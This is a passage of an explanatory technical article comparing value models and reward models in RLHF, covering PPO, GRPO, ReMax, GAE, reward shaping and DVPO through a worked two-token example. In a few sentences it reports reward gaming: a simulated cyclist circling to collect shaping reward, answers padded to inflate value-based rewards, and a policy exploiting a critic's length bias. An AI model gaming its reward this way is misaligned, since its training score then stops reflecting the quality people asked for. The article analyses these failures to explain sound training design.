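# Value Models versus Reward Models as Feedback in RLHF

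## How does a language model learn from a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Pretraining on a large body of text sets those probabilities so that the model predicts text well. Predicting text well doesn't make the model a useful assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question on a web page may well be another question. RLHF shifts the probabilities so that answers people prefer become more likely.

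The signal for changing the language model's probabilities usually comes from a reward model, a second network that takes a finished answer and outputs one number as its score. Many training set-ups also include a value model, which predicts that score after every token. The two networks are much alike, and engineers often start one from a copy of the other. Whether training needs both, and which should guide it, depends on how the score changes those probabilities.

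### From preferences to a score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the three-stage pipeline at OpenAI when they retrained the language model GPT-3 to make InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) still describes the same three stages as the typical pipeline.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the OpenAI team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. But good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or safety there is often no single correct answer, so comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one.

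So in the second stage the contractors ranked answers that the models had produced, between four and nine for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$. The team then took a fine-tuned language model, removed its last layer, put a single numerical output in its place, and trained the result to predict the preferences. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

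$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. If two answers score 1 and 0, the formula predicts that people will choose the first 73% of the time; with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 the figure drops to 55%. Training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is large when the reward model gives a low probability to the choice that the person made. The data are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models in one of their tests predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from at almost the same rate.

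This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 1 means something only in comparison with the scores of other answers to that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set the overall level by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

The third stage trains the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule that gives each next token a probability. It writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 in this case, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

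$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, normally the one from the first stage. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's answers, of the answer's log-probability under $\pi$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its price. Without this term the policy could wander off to odd texts that the reward model happens to overrate. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, point out why the danger grows during training: the reward model learned from a fixed stock of answers, while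 the policy keeps moving, so its errors tend to be worst in the regions that the policy now visits most.

The pipeline worked well enough to become standard. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and a separate group who had supplied no training data showed similar preferences. For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the finished answer and returns 0 or 1. The policy can then be trained in the same way.

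### Writing as a sequence of decisions

Ouyang and colleagues describe the third stage as a "bandit" problem, in which the policy gives one response, receives one reward, and the episode ends. The policy writes that response one token at a time, so a finer description treats each token as a decision. The state $s_t$ is the prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far), and the action $a_t$ is the next token. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) defines the next state as the old one with the new token appended, so the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling.

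The reward $r_t$ is zero at every token except the last, $T$, where it equals the reward model's score. The return is the total reward from a given token onwards. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, the paper that introduced a method for guiding the policy with a value model trained in advance (DVPO), write it as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k = \gamma^{\,T-t}\, r(x,y).$$

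The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. From here on we assume $\gamma = 1$, so every token of an answer has the same return, which is the final score.

Three further quantities are averages of the return, and they carry most of the argument about reward and value models:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t], \qquad Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t, a_t], \qquad A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$$

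The value $V$ of a prefix is the expected final score of the answer if policy $\pi$ finishes it. The action value $Q$ is the expected final score after a particular next token is added. The advantage $A = Q - V$ is how much that token changes the expected score. Appending a token is deterministic and produces no reward until the answer is complete, so a token's action value is the value of the longer prefix it creates or, for the last token, the final score. Each advantage is therefore the change in value from one prefix to the next, and the advantages over a whole answer add up to the final score minus the value at the start.

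### A two-token example

Suppose every answer has two tokens. The first is A or B, and the second is "good" or "bad". The reward model gives A-good a reward of 1, A-bad 0, B-good 0.6 and B-bad 0.4. A weak policy picks A or B with equal chance, then writes "good" 30% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B.

After A the expected score is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$. After B it is $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. At the start, with both equally likely, it is 0.4. Those three values give every advantage:

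| Answer | Score | Probability | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-good | 1 | 15% | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| A-bad | 0 | 35% | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| B-good | 0.6 | 25% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| B-bad | 0.4 | 25% | +0.1 | −0.1 |

In the first row, −0.1 and +0.7 sum to 0.6, which is the score of 1 minus the starting value of 0.4. The best of the four answers begins with a token that lowers the expected score under this policy.

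### The policy gradient

The expected score is a sum over all possible answers, each one's probability times its score. Training has to find the direction in which to nudge the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that this sum rises. No one can list all possible answers, but a small piece of calculus avoids the need. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the derivative of the whole sum is again an average over answers that the policy itself produces, and a sample of rollouts (answers sampled during training) can estimate it. The log-probability of an answer is in turn the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The result is the policy gradient:

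$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right], \qquad \Psi_t = r(x,y)$$

The language model samples an answer, and training then raises the log-probability of each of its tokens in proportion to a weight $\Psi_t$, or lowers it if the weight is negative. In this basic form, every token's weight is the answer's final score.

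*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists several other weights that give the same average push, including the return minus a baseline, the action value and the advantage. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average push unchanged because the probabilities of all next tokens sum to one, so equal weights on every token cancel out when averaged over the policy's samples. The baseline may depend on the prefix, but not on the token whose weight it adjusts. Without a baseline, the scores can all be positive, and then training pushes up every sampled token and the policy leans towards whatever it happened to sample. If the expected score is subtracted, training pushes down the tokens in below-average answers. This also removes the arbitrary constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves in the scores for each prompt.

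Weighting a token by the reward minus a baseline can give the same average as weighting it by its true advantage, but with much more noise. In the example, the baseline is the starting value of 0.4. The answer ends in "good" in 30% of the rollouts that begin with token A, and A then gets a weight of +0.6. In the other 70% it gets −0.4. The mean is −0.1, which is exactly A's advantage, but the standard deviation is about 0.46. It therefore takes 21 rollouts that begin with A to bring the standard error of the average weight down to 0.1, the size of the advantage. If the weight were the true advantage, A would get −0.1 every time.

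Schulman and colleagues note that the advantage yields almost the lowest possible variance, but that an algorithm must estimate it because its true value is unknown. The algorithms in common use differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### PPO: a critic and a clip

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) and tested it on simulated robots and video games. In each round of RLHF with PPO, the policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm computes an estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ for every token. The algorithm then updates the policy with several gradient steps on that batch, discards the batch, and begins a new round.

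Taking several steps on one batch saves effort but invites trouble, since after the first step the answers no longer come from the current policy. PPO's remedy is the clip. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big),$$

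with $\varepsilon$ at, say, 0.2. If B had a probability of 50% and a positive advantage, the objective stops rewarding further increases once B reaches 60%. For a token with a negative advantage the incentive to reduce it ends at 40%. At the first step $\rho_t$ is 1 everywhere and the clip has no effect: the update is the plain policy gradient. In tests on seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with the clip at 0.2 and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty. The clip restrains the size of the update. It has no bearing on which tokens deserve credit; that depends on $\hat A_t$.

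To compute $\hat A_t$, PPO uses a critic, a value model $V_\psi$ that trains alongside the policy. After each batch, PPO updates the critic to reduce the squared error between its prediction at every token and the return that followed. Ouyang and colleagues initialised their critic from the reward model's parameters. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward model as frozen, so that the goal stays fixed, and the critic as trainable, because expected returns change when the policy does. A standard PPO run therefore holds four large networks: policy, reference model, reward model and critic.

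The critic's predictions enter through generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of the 2015 paper. It starts from the one-step change in the predicted score,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\psi(s_{t+1}) - V_\psi(s_t),$$

with the value after the last token set to zero, and then adds up the present and later changes with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

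The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the algorithm relies on the critic. Suppose the policy has written A-good and the critic's values are exact. The changes are −0.1 for A and +0.7 for "good". At $\lambda = 0$ each token's weight is its own change, which is its true advantage. At $\lambda = 1$ the weight for A is the sum of both changes, 0.6, which is the final score minus the starting value, so the critic serves only as a baseline. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the weight for A is $-0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.7$, or about 0.57, which is close to its weight at $\lambda = 1$.

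A low $\lambda$ looks better here only because the critic is exact. Suppose the critic wrongly put the value after A at 0.6. At $\lambda = 0$, the token A would then receive +0.2 in every rollout that contains it, and more data would not help. At $\lambda = 1$, the mistake cancels out of A's weight, which is again 0.6 or −0.4 depending on the ending. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise, which more samples can average out, because a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

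In practice, PPO for language models usually applies the KL penalty at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) defines the reward at each token as the reward model's score, which is normally present only at the last token, minus $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for that token. The rewards before the last token are therefore not quite zero, but they measure only drift from the reference model, not the quality of the answer. The two-token example omits this penalty.

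### GRPO and ReMax: no critic

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic for two reasons. A critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It may also be hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token, because the reward model usually scores only the last one.

GRPO gets its baseline from more sampling. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and every token $t$ of answer $i$ receives the same weight:

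$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO otherwise resembles PPO, including the clip, but it subtracts the KL term directly in the objective rather than in the rewards. With 64 answers per question, GRPO raised the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. The baseline was the same model before reinforcement learning, so the results show that a gain of this size is possible without a critic, though a critic might have increased it.

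In the example, a group of twenty answers that exactly matches the policy's probabilities contains three A-good, seven A-bad, five B-good and five B-bad answers. The mean score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.35. Both tokens get +1.73 in A-good, −1.15 in A-bad, +0.58 in B-good and 0 in B-bad. The token A receives an average of −0.29 over the ten answers that contain it, which is its advantage of −0.1 divided by the standard deviation. The group as a whole correctly pushes the probability of A down, although the three A-good answers push it strongly up.

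Later versions of GRPO change some details. *DRA-GRPO* describes a proposal to stop dividing by the standard deviation and to stop dividing each answer's contribution to the objective by its length. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), both on mathematical reasoning, omit the KL penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* does so to encourage exploration, and it also discards any group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, since equal scores leave nothing to compare.

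ReMax, an earlier critic-free method, needs only one extra answer per prompt. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, it lets the policy write a greedy answer, taking the most probable token at each step, and uses that answer's score as the baseline:

$$\Psi_t = r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y), \qquad \bar y = \text{the greedy answer}$$

A and B are tied in the example. If the tie goes to A, the greedy answer is A-bad, because "bad" is the more likely word after A. The baseline is then 0, below the expected score of 0.4. The average gradient is still correct, as it is with any baseline fixed before the tokens are sampled, but a baseline of 0 removes none of the noise.

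Besta and colleagues report that recent systems for training reasoning models often use GRPO-style methods, largely because removing the critic reduces memory use and simplifies large-scale sampling. They still consider PPO a relevant design and say that its critic assigns credit to individual tokens more faithfully.

### One score, many tokens

Reinforcement learning has long had a name for the difficulty underneath all this. Schulman and colleagues call the delay between an action and its effect on reward the credit assignment problem, and they trace the term to work from 1961. Suppose the policy has just written A-good and the reward model has returned 1. These are the weights that the two tokens would receive, with an exact critic wherever a rule uses one:

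| Rule | Weight on "A" | Weight on "good" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 1 | 1 |
| ReMax, greedy answer A-bad | 1 | 1 |
| Score minus starting value | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| GRPO, group of twenty | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| GAE, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| GAE, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.57 | 0.7 |
| GAE, $\lambda = 0$ | −0.1 | 0.7 |

Only the last rule makes A less likely. All the others make it more likely because of a success that came from the second token. Over many rollouts, the more frequent failures of A-bad outweigh this, so the average update is right but individual updates are noisy. Huang and colleagues likewise argue that critic-free methods have high variance and unstable training because they give every token the same score. The problem is small with two tokens but larger in longer answers. In a thousand-token proof, one wrong step can spoil the score, and every other token is then made less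 likely by the same push as the mistake.

The value after A, 0.3, would separate A from "good", but no rollout contains it. The reward model returns 1 or 0 for each answer that begins with A, and 0.3 is the average of those rewards over the continuations this particular policy would write.

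## How does a value model differ from a reward model, and how can it enter the update?

A value model differs from a reward model in its training targets and in the tokens at which its outputs are meaningful. It can learn a value such as 0.3 from many rollouts, even though no single rollout contains that number.

### What the two networks learn

The Bradley-Terry loss uses the reward model's output at the last token of each answer and ignores its outputs at earlier tokens. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested whether those earlier outputs carry any information. The test truncated two answers to the same prompt at the halfway point and measured how often the model scored the preferred answer higher. Across seven base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, standard reward models did so 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On complete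 answers, the same models did so 84% to 94% of the time.

A value model needs a target at every token, and there are two standard ways to supply one. The Monte Carlo loss is the squared error that PPO's critic also minimises:

$$\big(\hat V(s_t) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Here $\hat V$ is the value model's output, as opposed to the true value $V^\pi$. The prediction that minimises the average squared error is the mean score of the answers that share the prefix. In the two-token example, answers that begin with A score 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, and $0.3(1-v)^2 + 0.7v^2$ is smallest at $v = 0.3$. The temporal-difference loss instead compares each prediction with the next one,

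$$\big(\hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t+1})\big)^2,$$

and treats $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ as a fixed target. Only the last prediction has the score itself as its target. At the start of the example, the targets are 0.3 and 0.5 equally often, so the prediction settles at 0.4. With real text, the network hardly ever meets the same long prefix twice and has to generalise from similar ones.

Nikulkov added both losses, with small weights, to the Bradley-Terry loss and used the reward model's own final output as the target score. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to between 58% and 89%, depending on the base model, while accuracy on complete answers barely changed. The first half of an answer therefore holds information about the final preference that the usual training leaves unused. However, ranking two prefixes correctly is easier than predicting their expected scores. In a separate check, the outputs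 matched the expected scores only approximately, with smaller errors at longer prefixes.

A single network can serve as both a value model and a reward model because its output at any token depends only on that token and the ones before it. As Besta and colleagues note, one pass over an answer gives the values at all positions. At the last token, the two models have the same task. At earlier tokens, the value model predicts how the answer will turn out rather than judging the text so far. A clumsy opening therefore has a high value if the policy usually recovers from it, and a promising partial proof has a low value if the policy usually gets the rest wrong.

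### The same prefix under a stronger policy

This forecast depends on which policy finishes the text. Suppose the policy improves and now writes "good" 90% of the time after A, while everything else stays the same.

| Quantity | Weak policy | Stronger policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of A-good, A-bad, B-good, B-bad | 1, 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1, 0, 0.6, 0.4 |
| Value after A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Value after B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
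| Value at the start | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Advantage of A | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Advantage of B | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Advantage of "good" after A | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Advantage of "bad" after A | −0.3 | −0.9 |

Choosing A was a mistake for the weak policy but is the right move for the stronger one, even though people's preferences haven't changed. "Good" after A loses most of its credit because it is now expected. B's advantage also changes sign, although the policy handles B exactly as before, because the average that B is compared to has gone up.

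A reward model's errors can also grow as the policy drifts, but the correct score of A-good is still 1, whoever wrote it. A value model's correct output changes with the policy, which is why PPO retrains its critic after every batch. A value model trained once on stored answers learns values for the mixture of writers that produced them. How much harm this does depends on how the update uses the value.

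### Level and change

In robotics, an action value has to average over all the places where a movement might end. Text generation, as *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) sets it out, has no such randomness, so

$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \quad \text{for } t < T, \qquad Q^\pi(s_T,a_T) = r(x,y).$$

Write $v_t$ for the value of the prefix $s_t$, and let $v_{T+1}$ stand for the final score. The advantage of token $t$ is then $v_{t+1} - v_t$, and the sum over an answer is

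$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (v_{t+1} - v_t) = r(x,y) - v_1.$$

Every value in between is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel whether or not they are right. If a value model put the value after A at 0.8, or at −5, the changes along A-good would still add up to 0.6. An error in the middle of an answer moves credit from one token to a neighbour but doesn't change the total.

After token $t$, the value is at level $v_{t+1}$, having changed by $v_{t+1} - v_t$ at that token. The level reflects the token's own effect, but also how easy the prompt is and what all the earlier tokens achieved. Suppose a blunder on an easy question lowers the expected score from 0.9 to 0.8, while a clever step on a hard question raises it from 0.1 to 0.3. Judged by level, the blunder looks much better (0.8 against 0.3), even though it changed the score by −0.1 and the clever step changed it by +0.2. Token-level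 credit must therefore be the change, since only the change isolates the token's own effect. Taking the change also cancels the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores, which remains in the level.

Nikulkov notes that most tokens in a typical answer hardly affect its quality. At such a token in a good answer, the value is high but barely changes from the previous token. One test answer listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8. The output of the reward model with the two added losses dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed. A standard reward model's output on the same answer was noise.

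### Four places in the update

A value model can serve as a baseline, a source of extra rewards (shaping), a replacement for the advantage, or a substitute for the reward model. In the table below, the stronger policy is in training, but the value model still holds the weak policy's values of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, although its outputs on finished answers are correct. The two middle columns show the average weight on each first token over many rollouts.

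| Role of the value model | Weight on token $t$ | On A | On B | Effect of errors in its values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | $r(x,y) - \hat V(s_t)$ | +0.5 | +0.1 | More noise |
| Shaping reward | Sum of shaped rewards from $t$ onwards | +0.5 | +0.1 | More noise; same best policy |
| Replacement for the advantage | $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$ | −0.1 | +0.1 | Biased update |
| Final-token score as the reward | $\hat V(x,y)$ | +0.9 | +0.5 | Different best policy, if finished answers get wrong scores |

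The true advantages are +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, a gap of 0.4 in A's favour. Only this gap affects the average update, because adding the same amount to both weights cancels out. Three of the four rules reproduce the gap despite the outdated values, but the replacement rule pushes the policy towards B.

### Baseline

When the value model is used as a baseline, each token's weight is the final score minus the predicted value of the prefix before it. GAE with $\lambda = 1$ uses the critic this way. An error in $\hat V(s_t)$ cannot bias the update, because a baseline that depends only on the prefix adds zero to the gradient on average.

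Errors in the baseline increase the number of samples needed. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of A, governs the weak policy's first choice. The average push on this parameter is −0.05 whether the baseline is the correct 0.4 or a badly wrong 0.9, but the variance of the push is 0.0275 with the correct baseline and 0.09 with the wrong one. Training with the wrong baseline therefore needs about 3.3 times as many rollouts for the same precision.

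In practice, the choice of baseline can affect the direction of the update as well as its noise. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that the policy that writes the answers is rarely identical to the policy in training. It may be a few updates old, and even with the same parameters, the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities. The standard correction multiplies each token's weight by the ratio of the two probabilities. With exact ratios, the baseline still cancels on average, but engineers usually clip or truncate the ratios to reduce noise, and then it no longer cancels. Han and Hu analyse a remedy called score centering. It subtracts the average of the ratio-weighted gradient term, which is no longer zero after clipping.

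### Shaping reward

A shaping reward is an extra reward that a designer adds along the way to speed up learning, but it can easily go wrong. The slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point and collected the reward on every lap.

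Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and pays the difference at each step:

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Without discounting, a full circle now earns nothing, because the agent loses on the way back exactly what it gained on the way out. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with these extra rewards if and only if it is optimal without them. They also proved that no other form of extra reward guarantees this unless the designer knows more about the problem.

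For text, the proof takes one line. Let the potential be the value model's output, set $\gamma = 1$, and let the potential be zero once the answer is complete. By telescoping, the rewards over a whole answer add up to

$$r(x,y) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = r(x,y) - \Phi(x).$$

The subtracted term depends only on the prompt, so it lowers every policy's score by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore doesn't change, however inaccurate the value model is.

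The general proof, which also covers random transitions, starts from the Bellman equation for the action values of the best policy, with $s'$ for the next state and $R$ for the immediate reward:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the Bellman equation for $Q^*$, then adding and subtracting $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets, gives the Bellman equation of a problem with reward $R + F$. Its solution is $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ doesn't depend on the action, shaping doesn't change the best action in any state. Klassen adds that, for any policy, shaping lowers both the action values and the state values by $\Phi(s)$. The advantage is the difference between the two, so it doesn't change, and neither does the exact policy gradient.

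The potential must be zero at the end. If the potential of a finished answer were $\hat V(x,y)$, the total would be $r(x,y) + \hat V(x,y) - \hat V(x)$, and the policy could raise its total by producing answers that the value model overrates.

It is equally essential to reward changes in the value rather than its level. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two approaches for robots, where direct shaping rewards the current potential at every step and potential-based shaping rewards only its improvement. Suppose the reward at each token of an answer is the value itself. If the value stays around 0.5, a 200-token answer accumulates about 100 before its final score, and padding it to 400 tokens doubles that total. If the reward is instead the change in value, padding that leaves the value unchanged adds nothing.

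Shaping differs from a baseline only if the algorithm gives less weight to distant rewards. If the algorithm simply adds up all later rewards, the shaped rewards from token $t$ onwards sum to $r(x,y) - \Phi(s_t)$, which is the weight with $\Phi$ as the baseline. In GAE, the one-step changes $\delta_t$ are the original rewards plus a shaping reward with the critic as the potential, and a $\lambda$ below 1 shrinks the later ones. Feedback then arrives close to the token that caused it, but the update is biased because the critic's errors no longer cancel completely.

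The theorem also covers only which policies are optimal, not how quickly the learner finds one. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial action values and on the original rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that for several algorithms that learn action values, shaping produces the same updates as using the potential as the initial guess. Shaping therefore speeds up learning when that guess is good, but a bad guess slows learning until the data correct it.

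### Replacement for the advantage

The weight on a token can also be the change in predicted value at that token and nothing else:

$$\Psi_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

This is GAE with $\lambda = 0$. For every token before the last, the final score affects the weight only through what the value model has learned. This keeps noise low, because a token gets the same weight whatever follows it. Huang and colleagues use their global value model this way in DVPO, except that the weight is the predicted action value itself rather than a change in value.

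At any given prefix, the level and the change give the same average update, because they differ only by $\hat V(s_t)$, which acts as a baseline. With levels, however, the weak policy's A and B get +0.3 and +0.5, so A becomes less likely only because B is reinforced more.

The errors are more serious in this role. Nothing in later rollouts can correct a wrong $\hat V$, and even a perfect value model becomes wrong once the policy has changed. Let $\mu$ be the policy whose values the model learned, $\pi$ the policy in training, and $J$ the expected final score on a prompt. Along any answer, the advantages of $\mu$ add up to the final score minus $V^\mu(x)$. Averaging over answers that $\pi$ writes gives

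$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - V^\mu(x) = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

This is the performance difference lemma. The lecture notes *Performance Difference Lemma* derive it for general decision problems and cite *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002).

In the example, $\mu$ is the weak policy and $\pi$ the stronger one. An answer that begins with A gets −0.1 for A and, on average, $0.9 \times 0.7 - 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ for the second token, for a total of 0.5. An answer that begins with B gets 0.1 for B and, on average, 0 for the second token. The mean of 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.3, which matches the rise in expected score from 0.4 to 0.7.

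Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, raising the left side of the lemma is the same as raising the true objective, however outdated $\mu$ is. A training method can therefore use an old policy's advantages as token rewards, provided it gives each token the sum of all the advantages from that token to the end. This sum is $r(x,y) - V^\mu(s_t)$, the weight with the old value as a baseline. The replacement rule keeps only the first term, which is −0.1 for A, and omits the +0.6 that the stronger policy earns afterward.

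The omission does no harm at the start of training, when $\pi$ equals $\mu$. A policy's advantages average to zero at every prefix when that policy picks the tokens, so the missing terms are zero on average. Once $\pi$ has learned to write better continuations than $\mu$, the missing terms are positive on average, and the rule gives the earlier tokens no credit for leading to those continuations.

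Applied fully, the replacement rule makes the policy choose, at every prefix, the token that would be best if $\mu$ wrote everything after it. In reinforcement learning, this is called one step of policy improvement. With exact values, the new policy can't be worse than $\mu$, because the best token at any prefix has an advantage of at least zero, and by the lemma the gains add up. But it may not be the best policy. In the example, it writes B-good and scores 0.6. Improving it further requires estimating the values again, this time for the new policy. That policy always writes "good" after A, so the value after A is now 1, and a second step of improvement picks A. Looking two tokens ahead would have found A-good at once. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that such look-ahead has done clearly better than single steps in experiments,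 notably when reinforcement learning is combined with tree search.

PPO also relies on the advantages of an older policy, but only for a short time. Han and Hu show that PPO's unclipped objective is a linear approximation to the true objective around the policy that generated the batch. Its gradient generally differs from the true gradient once the policy has moved, and improvement is assured only near the original policy. Kakade and Langford make the same point with an update that mixes the old policy and the improved one. Mixing in a small enough share of the new policy raises the expected score if its tokens have a positive average advantage at the prefixes the old policy visits, but switching completely can lower the score considerably. PPO's clip discourages large moves, and its critic gets new data after every batch. A frozen value model gets no new data, and a clip limits how far the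 policy moves in one round but not over the whole run.

Errors in the value model add a further risk, which the lemma bounds. If the value model is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the token with the highest estimated value at a prefix can be up to $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. Over an answer of $T$ tokens, the policy can end up $2\varepsilon T$ below $\mu$. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.001, the bound is 1, the full difference in reward between success and failure under a verifier. A loss that large would require errors in the wrong direction at every token, and real errors will partly cancel. For discounted problems, Kakade and Langford cite a similar bound of $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

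In practice, a frozen value model can be good enough as a critic, at least when the update still includes the final score. Nikulkov ran PPO with the network trained on all three losses, using its last-token output as the reward and its other outputs as the critic's values, without further training. Scores from a validation reward model were about the same as for PPO with an ordinary critic, and the run used 27% less peak memory and took 19% less time per step.

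### Final-token score as the reward

Nikulkov's network had learned from preferences to score finished answers. A value model trained only to forecast scores also produces an output at the last token, and it can stand in for the reward model or the verifier:

$$\Psi_t = \hat V(x,y), \quad \text{usually minus a baseline}$$

If the value model's outputs at earlier tokens serve as the baseline, errors there only add noise, but errors on finished answers change the objective. If the value model gave B-good 1.1 instead of 0.6, the best policy would always write B-good, and more rollouts would only make training reach that policy faster. Ordinary reward models have the same weakness. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes them as proxies for a true reward that is hard to specify. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, rewarded a policy with a frozen critic's last-token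 output, and the policy learned to exploit its length bias.

A designer can give the value model this role without intending to. Suppose each token's reward is the change in the value model's estimate, as in shaping, but the reward model is gone and the value model also supplies the final score. The rewards then add up to $\hat V(x,y) - \hat V(x)$, so the policy that maximises them maximises the value model's own estimate for the finished answer. The guarantee of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply, because it assumes that the original reward is still in the sum.

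## How is a value model trained in advance and used without a reward model?

Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO) uses a frozen value model as a replacement for the advantage. Huang and colleagues call it a global value model (GVM), because they want one model to guide any policy. They argue that a reward model followed by a critic adds no information to a value model trained directly on the same data. The algorithm has four steps:

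1. Collect finished answers, each with a score.
2. Train the GVM to predict the score from every token of those answers, then freeze it.
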